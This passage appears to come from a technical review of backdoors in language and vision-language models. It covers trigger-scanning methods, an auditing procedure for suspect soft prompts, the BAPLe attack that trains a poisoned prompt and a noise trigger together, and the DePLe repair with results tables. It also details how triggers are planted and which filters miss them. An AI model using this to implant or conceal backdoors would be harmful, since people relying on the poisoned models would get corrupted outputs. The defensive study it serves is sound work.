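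The researchers tested ToxScreen on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model, trained to classify film reviews. Five copies were clean, and five had a backdoor that made them classify reviews containing "Tell me seriously." as positive. Before searching, the researchers blacklisted words that the original model already associated strongly with one class, 3,088 for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative". The probability threshold for blacklisting is hard to set, because lowering it from 0.80 to 0.65 for "positive" would remove 10,148 words, a third of the vocabulary, perhaps including the trigger.

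The search also penalises candidates that produce internal activations similar to those of genuine reviews from the target class. With both measures, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another, the only two for which the paper lists three-token results. The scores also separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, but the researchers drew the boundary after seeing the results. The test was also small, covering ten copies of one small model and a single trigger.

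The same group did a much larger test in Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), *CSO-LLM*, with an improved penalty. It measures whether a candidate moves a negative review's activations in the direction of genuine positive reviews. Each candidate gets the score

J = M + 50C

where M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class, and C is the penalty. Lower scores are better. In one poisoned model, "Effective" had M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, so J = 16.6. "Seriously" had M = 0.798 and C = 0.100, so J = 5.8. Ranked by M alone, "seriously" was 830th, behind a crowd of positive words. With the penalty it was second.

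On a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics, the search with the penalty caught 38 of 40 poisoned models and raised one false alarm on ten clean ones. It also recovered 75 of the 80 planted trigger tokens, while DBS recovered one. Without the penalty, the search caught none of the poisoned models and flagged all ten clean ones. The search is slow, taking 1,400 minutes (nearly a day) on a high-end GPU for one model with 0.6 billion parameters.

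### Running the scan on a soft prompt

All these studies put the backdoor in the model's weights, but the scan needs only inputs and answers. With a suspect soft prompt for film reviews, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Take 150 negative reviews that the frozen model classifies correctly with the suspect prompt loaded.
2. Insert a word into each review and record the share that becomes positive. Repeat for every word in the vocabulary.
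3. Train a new prompt for the same frozen model on trusted reviews, and run the same scan with it.
4. Rank the words by the difference between the two shares, and retest the top ones on other reviews.

The subtraction should cancel most of the model's own word biases. If "superb" makes the model label 40% of negative reviews positive with either prompt, its difference is zero. The subtraction needs no blacklist, so a badly set limit can't delete the trigger.

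For BERT's 30,000 words, each scan takes 4.5 million runs, so scanning both prompts takes 9 million. Searching for triggers that force "negative" as well doubles the total. Each run is a single classification, with no text to write or judge. The auditor can also start with ten reviews per word and drop words that change fewer than half of them. This first pass takes 300,000 runs per scan, and a trigger that works 99% of the time has almost no chance of failing it.

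*WeDef* (2022) describes a similar scan that Kurita and colleagues proposed in 2020 for poisoned models. It inserts each word into 100 clean texts and flags any word that changes the answer for more than 90% of them. A limited search of research preprints found no study that had scanned a vocabulary with a suspect soft prompt loaded, with or without a trusted prompt for comparison.

The closest work, *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), is on image generators. For each LoRA add-on to Stable Diffusion, it scanned the full vocabulary for trigger tokens, using 200 clean add-ons to decide what counts as unusual. It flagged 96.6% of 840 backdoored add-ons and 11% of 840 clean ones, and a trigger token was among the top five candidates 99.4% of the time.

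Their scan takes less than four seconds because it measures how the add-on changes the processing of each word, without generating pictures. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* doesn't run the model, and it identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Neither shortcut works for a soft prompt, because a soft prompt changes no weights and its effect on a word appears only when the frozen model runs.

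### What to compare the suspect prompt with

The frozen model without any prompt would be a poor reference, though it would take less work to use. Any prompt for film reviews changes how the model responds to words about films, so even a prompt without a backdoor would produce many differences. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared backdoored language models with their base models, two results looked like detections until the researchers checked their control models.

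A trusted prompt for the same task is closer to such a control. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) made a similar comparison, testing three known trigger words on an original model, a clean fine-tuned version and a poisoned one. The attack success rate was much higher on the poisoned version. Trusted prompts will still differ somewhat in their word biases, so the auditor should train several and measure how much their scores vary.

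The subtraction can miss a backdoor in the frozen model itself, because the trigger may work with both prompts, which would make the difference between its scores close to zero. The auditor should therefore also check the trusted prompt's own scores for meaningless words that change nearly every answer.

As Li and colleagues note in *CSO-LLM*, anyone who has a clean model could just use it, and the same is true of a clean prompt. Comparing a suspect prompt with a trusted one, like repairing the suspect prompt, is therefore worthwhile mainly when the trusted prompt is less accurate or when the auditor wants evidence against a provider. However, a less accurate prompt is also a noisier reference for the comparison.

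### Two known triggers

This scan should easily detect the rare-word attack on film reviews. On BERT, the attack success rates of the poisoned and clean prompts differed by nearly 90 points. With 150 reviews per word, sampling noise alone would seldom produce a gap above 25 points, even among 30,000 words. Differences between clean prompts would add to the noise, but probably not enough to hide the trigger "cf".

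The auditor may not need the exact trigger. Liu and Zhang found that most fragments of a trigger, and most words with similar embeddings, also activated the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the response, up to 97% of the time. If poisoned prompts behave the same way, a scan has several chances to find each backdoor.

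TrojFSP's trigger is a sentence structure, so a scan for trigger words has little to find. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives a template that such attacks use, consisting of a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a verb phrase and a full stop. "When the lights went up, the audience looked bored" fits it. Inserting a single word, such as "when", into "The audience looked bored" adds neither the subordinate clause nor the comma.

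Filters that check each incoming text also have trouble with this trigger. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that a meaningless word raises perplexity a lot, so a large drop after deleting a word is suspicious. ONION can be used whether the backdoor is in a prompt or in the weights. In the *CSO-LLM* tests, it detected "mb" but missed "Tell me seriously", which consists of ordinary words. A rewritten sentence is also hard for ONION to detect, because no single word in it is out of place.

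*RAP*, by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), adjusts the embedding of a rare word so that adding it to a clean text lowers the probability of the predicted class by, say, 0.1. On a triggered text, the backdoor's effect is so strong that adding the word hardly changes the probability, so the filter flags texts whose probability is unusually stable. They found that in one poisoned model, the trigger "cf" forced the target class 99.6% of the time even when the rest of the text was random words.

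Zheng and colleagues extend their untested claim about ONION to RAP, where it is less convincing. If the sentence structure controls the answer, adding one word at the front should leave the answer stable, and RAP should detect that. RAP might fail because the extra word disturbs the structure and weakens the backdoor, but this needs to be tested.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, designed a filter for such triggers. The filter replaces the words that carry meaning with words typical of another class, but keeps the punctuation and words like "when" and "if". A clean text should then change class. In their example, a poisoned model labels "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" as positive, and still does so after the filter makes the wording even more negative. The filter could work with a soft prompt,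 but only once triggered texts start to arrive.

Before accepting a prompt, an auditor could scan for trigger sentence structures instead of trigger words. A paraphrasing model could rewrite 150 negative reviews to fit each of 100 templates, which takes only 15,000 rewrites and 15,000 runs per prompt. Comparing the results with the trusted prompt's would again help, because clumsy paraphrases can change the answer without any backdoor. But an attacker could choose a structure that the auditor didn't test.

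## BAPLe++: repairing a suspect prompt by learning a new one

An auditor who suspects a prompt but can't find its trigger can train a replacement, using the suspect only as an example of what to avoid. Khan and colleagues propose this for medical image models in *BAPLe++*. Their repair method, DePLe, cut the average attack success rate from 96% to 40% without lowering average clean accuracy. But it discards every vector of the suspect prompt, so it replaces the prompt rather than removing a backdoor from it.

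### A trigger and a prompt trained together

Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *BAPLe*. The attacker is a provider who uses a few labelled scans to tune a prompt for a hospital's CLIP-like model. The trigger combines a small logo or piece of text in the corner, like those often found on medical images, with a faint noise pattern. The pattern is the same for every image and changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

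The attacker chooses the logo in advance but learns the noise δ together with the prompt p, by minimising

Σ_clean L(f(x; p), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f((x + δ) ⊕ logo; p), t)

Here ⊕ places the logo on the image, and t is the target class. Each training step can adjust both the prompt p and the noise δ. The noise can move images towards the description of the target class, while the prompt moves that description towards the triggered images.

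The attack succeeded between 90.4% and 100% of the time across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Kather, a set of bowel-tissue images in nine classes, the attacker poisoned only 8 of 288 training images. On one model, the logo alone succeeded 82.8% of the time and the noise alone 93.7%, compared with 99.9% for both together.

A peer reviewer of *BAPLe* objected that no experiment isolates what the text prompt contributes. The researchers replied that their main aim was to show that prompt tuning is vulnerable. The objection still matters for repair because a new prompt can remove only the part of the attack that depends on the old one.

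Another reviewer recommended rejecting the paper because such attacks aren't a common concern in medical imaging. The reviewer has a fair point about how likely the attack is, since many scans come straight from a hospital's own machines and an outsider would have to alter them first.

### Moving a poisoned prompt to another model

Du and colleagues had moved poisoned prompts between datasets while keeping the same model. Khan and colleagues instead moved both the prompt and the trigger between models, using the same dataset and no retraining. They tested transfers between MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three chest X-ray datasets, and between PLIP and QuiltNet on three datasets of tissue images.

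They define two measures for the model that receives the prompt:

- Clean Accuracy Difference (CAD) = accuracy with a prompt trained on that model − accuracy with the transferred prompt
- Backdoor Accuracy Difference (BAD) = success of an attack trained on that model − success of the transferred attack

If an attack trained on BioMedCLIP succeeds 99% of the time and one transferred from MedCLIP succeeds 92% of the time, BAD is 0.07. An attack transfers well when both measures are near zero.

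On X-rays, attacks moved from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP had a BAD below 0.1. BioMedCLIP's own attacks succeed at least 99.6% of the time, so the transferred ones must have succeeded about 90% of the time or more. Attacks moved the other way became considerably weaker. Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet was about equally strong in both directions. It was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, a two-class dataset, where BAD was near zero.

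The paper doesn't explain the asymmetry on X-rays, but its other results suggest that BioMedCLIP is easier to attack. An older method that uses a fixed patch as its trigger succeeded 94% to 100% of the time when the attacker tuned a prompt on BioMedCLIP, but only 28% to 51% on MedCLIP. A trigger made for another model may therefore also succeed more easily on BioMedCLIP.

The DigestPath result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Clean accuracy fell substantially, so some of the apparent attack successes may be ordinary errors, as with Du and colleagues' transfers to unrelated tasks.

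It is also unclear whether the attack transfers because of the prompt or the trigger. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes single noise patterns that mislead CLIP models across datasets, tasks and models without a poisoned prompt. Testing the transferred trigger with a clean prompt would show how effective it is alone, but Khan and colleagues don't report this test.

### How DePLe trains the replacement

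DePLe trains a new prompt p, starting from fresh values, on a small set of clean labelled images. It keeps the suspect prompt p′ fixed as a reference. Let wᵢ be the text encoder's vector for class i with the new prompt and wᵢ′ its vector with the suspect prompt, both scaled to length 1. Training minimises

L_classification − (1/c) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ′ − wᵢ‖²

where c is the number of classes. The first term rewards correct answers on the clean images. The second rewards distance from the suspect prompt's class vectors, which the attacker had arranged to match triggered images.

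Suppose new prompt A has a classification loss of 0.20 and an average squared distance of 0.10 from the suspect prompt. Its total, the loss minus the distance, is 0.10. Prompt B has a slightly higher loss of 0.25, but its distance is 0.80, so its total is −0.55. Training minimizes the total, so B is the better solution.

A new prompt can be far from the suspect one and still keep the backdoor. Suppose the suspect prompt puts "pneumonia" at (1, 0, 0) and "healthy" at (0, 1, 0), and every image vector has a zero in third place. A new prompt could put the classes at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), each at a squared distance of 0.80 from its old position. But an image at (x, y, 0) would then score 0.6x and 0.6y instead of x and y, so every image, with or without the trigger, would get the same class as before.

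Real image vectors are unlikely to leave a direction this empty. Training a new prompt on clean images also doesn't reward rebuilding the backdoor. However, the second term rewards any movement away from the suspect prompt, even if it doesn't change how the model responds to the trigger.

### Results on twelve combinations

The table gives results in percent, averaged over all target classes. The last column is a rough estimate of what the attack success rate would be if the trigger had no effect after the repair. This estimate divides the new prompt's error rate evenly among the wrong classes, using the class counts in BAPLe's code repository.

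| Model | Dataset (classes) | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after | Rate expected from ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID (2) | 81.3 → 83.3 | 99.6 → 5.1 | 17 |
| MedCLIP | RSNA18 (3) | 61.0 → 68.0 | 99.5 → 33.4 | 16 |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC (5) | 47.2 → 50.5 | 99.1 → 19.2 | 12 |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID (2) | 84.1 → 83.4 | 100.0 → 54.4 | 17 |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 (3) | 63.6 → 57.7 | 99.9 → 30.8 | 21 |
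| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC (5) | 36.8 → 35.9 | 99.6 → 42.5 | 16 |
| PLIP | Kather (9) | 87.8 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 21.2 | under 1 |
| PLIP | PanNuke (2) | 83.4 → 83.7 | 96.4 → 46.6 | 16 |
| PLIP | DigestPath (2) | 90.2 → 90.7 | 96.8 → 36.9 | 9 |
| QuiltNet | Kather (9) | 89.3 → 96.2 | 95.5 → 66.6 | under 1 |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke (2) | 81.0 → 86.9 | 90.5 → 51.6 | 13 |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath (2) | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.0 → 66.4 | 10 |

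Clean accuracy rose in nine combinations and fell only for BioMedCLIP, by at most 5.9 points. The attack success rate fell in every combination, but in most cases it stayed far above what ordinary errors would produce. With its new prompt, QuiltNet classified 96% of clean Kather images correctly but still assigned the target class to two thirds of triggered images.

The best result, 5.1% for MedCLIP on COVID, is oddly low. With two classes and 83% accuracy, ordinary mistakes alone should give a rate nearer 17%. Either the new prompt biases the model against the target class in general, or the trigger now pushes images away from that class.

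Khan and colleagues compare DePLe with four methods that alter each image before classification and need no training or labels. Gaussian blur smooths the image. JPEG compression at quality 30 discards fine detail. Feature squeezing, here apparently a median filter, evens out small differences between neighbouring pixels. Pixel deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones. The table shows each method's average over the 12 combinations.

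| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 96.4 |
| Feature squeezing | 73.7 | 81.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| JPEG compression | 69.4 | 66.2 |
| Pixel deflection | 47.1 | 64.1 |
| DePLe | 76.8 | 39.6 |

DePLe had the lowest attack success rate in nine of the 12 combinations. Pixel deflection had a slightly lower rate for MedCLIP on RSNA18, but it cut accuracy there from 61% to 34%. JPEG compression had a lower rate for QuiltNet on two datasets. On DigestPath it also gave higher clean accuracy than DePLe, so DePLe isn't always the better choice, even for a user who can train prompts.

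Pixel deflection may even activate the backdoor. On DigestPath, it raised PLIP's attack success rate to 99.8% and cut clean accuracy to 54%. If deflection alone sent every image to the target class, accuracy averaged over the two possible targets would be 50%, close to what was observed. QuiltNet's results were similar, with 99.1% attack success and 49% clean accuracy. An auditor could check for this by deflecting clean images and counting how many are assigned the same class, but would need a clean prompt for comparison.

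### Why a new prompt doesn't stop the attack

DePLe's new prompt has never been trained on the trigger, so if the trigger still works two thirds of the time on Kather, the old prompt can't be wholly responsible. Khan and colleagues write that the backdoor resides in the prompt rather than in the model's weights. Nobody altered the weights, but the attacker optimised the noise against this frozen model and may have found a weakness that any prompt would share.

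The noise is a more likely cause than the logo, which seems to have very little effect on a prompt that nobody has trained to respond to it. When Hanif and colleagues trained a PLIP prompt with only two images per class, the attack success rate was 0.8%, probably because 5% of 18 images rounds down to no poisoned images.

Other attacks give mixed evidence about how well optimised noise works alone. Zhai and colleagues' optimised patch worked about half the time with a clean prompt. But when Bai and colleagues trained noise with a fixed prompt, it had almost no effect on images from new classes. Their noise was half as strong as BAPLe's, and it may have depended on the classes used in training.

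Bai and colleagues also show how to separate the effects of image and text. They gave BadCLIP's two encoders mismatched inputs, for example a triggered image with the text prompt generated for a clean one. On average, images matched the target class best when both sides had received the trigger. The equivalent test for BAPLe would pair the attacker's trigger with an honestly trained prompt. Khan and colleagues leave the attack success rate blank for their clean prompts, saying it isn't defined for them, but they could have measured it this way.

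If an honest prompt also assigned about 40% of triggered images to the target class, DePLe would have removed everything the poisoned prompt added. If it assigned only 10%, the new prompts would be unusually vulnerable, and something in DePLe's training would need explaining.

### The comparison with an ordinary fresh prompt

Comparing DePLe with a new prompt trained on the same clean images, but without DePLe's second term, would show whether that term is useful. Khan and colleagues trained such prompts, but they report only the effect on clean accuracy and give no figures for it. On Kather, DePLe was more accurate than the clean prompts in the earlier work, with 94.3% against 90.8% on PLIP and 96.2% against 89.9% on QuiltNet. This advantage disappeared when they removed the suspect prompt from the training objective.

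They conclude that pushing the class vectors away from the suspect prompt's also separates the classes better. That is plausible, but the improvement may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Pushing away from a clean prompt's vectors, or from arbitrary ones, might help just as much, and the paper reports neither test.

The paper gives no attack success rate for the ordinary fresh prompts, so they may resist the trigger as well as DePLe's do. If so, the reduction from 96% to 40% comes entirely from discarding the old prompt.

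In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on a CLIP model with a backdoor in its weights. They added learned vectors to the later layers of its image encoder, with training that pushes the encoder's internal features away from those of the suspect model. They did report attack success with and without this push. The table gives the rates, in percent, when other systems used the repaired encoder.

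| Task | No defence | New vectors, no push | New vectors with push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing captions | 95.1 | 81.2 | 0 |
| Finding images from text | 74.7 | 22.7 | 0 |

The push made a large difference here, but it may not do so in DePLe. A backdoor in an encoder can survive ordinary prompt tuning, whereas DePLe discards the poisoned prompt with or without a push.

A different training objective might deal better with the remaining 40%. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, also trained new text prompts for backdoored CLIP models, in two alternating steps:

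1. For each clean image, find faint noise that moves it towards the most likely wrong class.
2. Train the prompts to classify both the clean and the noisy image correctly.

Across seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 85.2% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at 58.9%. When the whole model was retrained on clean images instead, the strongest of these attacks still succeeded 95.7% of the time. Kong and colleagues didn't test poisoned prompts, but their method directly trains the prompt to resist misleading noise. That seems better suited to BAPLe's trigger than training the prompt to be far from a suspect one.

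### When to discard the third-party prompt

A user who can run DePLe already has what they need to train an ordinary prompt. In the paper's general setting, that means 32 labelled images per class, or 64 in total for a two-class task. Clean prompts trained on this much data averaged 75.5% accuracy over the 12 combinations, compared with 74.7% for the poisoned prompts. The supplied prompt therefore offered no advantage in accuracy, and a user with this much data should normally discard it.

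Less data may be enough for some tasks. The PLIP prompt trained on 18 Kather images, probably none poisoned, had 89.9% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a clean prompt trained on 288. This single result could be luck, since a poisoned prompt trained on 36 images scored 79.7%.

To choose between the supplied prompt and the new one, the user needs labelled images that neither was trained on. With 200 such images and accuracy around 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for each prompt, so a supplied prompt that scores two points higher may be no better. Even a real two-point advantage would seldom justify the risk of a backdoor.

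The decision is harder when the provider trained on thousands of images and the user has only a few dozen, because the supplied prompt may be much more accurate than any the user can train. DePLe is a poor fit for this case because it trains a new prompt from scratch on the user's images alone and moves it away from the better-trained supplied prompt. Jindal and colleagues' repair with a reconstructed trigger is more suitable, since it continues training the supplied prompt. If no trigger is found, paying for more labels may be safer than trusting the prompt.

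DePLe might still be useful to someone with enough data if its accuracy gains on Kather appear on other tasks. That user should compare it with the same training using a clean reference prompt, because a suspect reference gives its author some influence over the new prompt. Khan and colleagues leave attacks designed against DePLe to future work.
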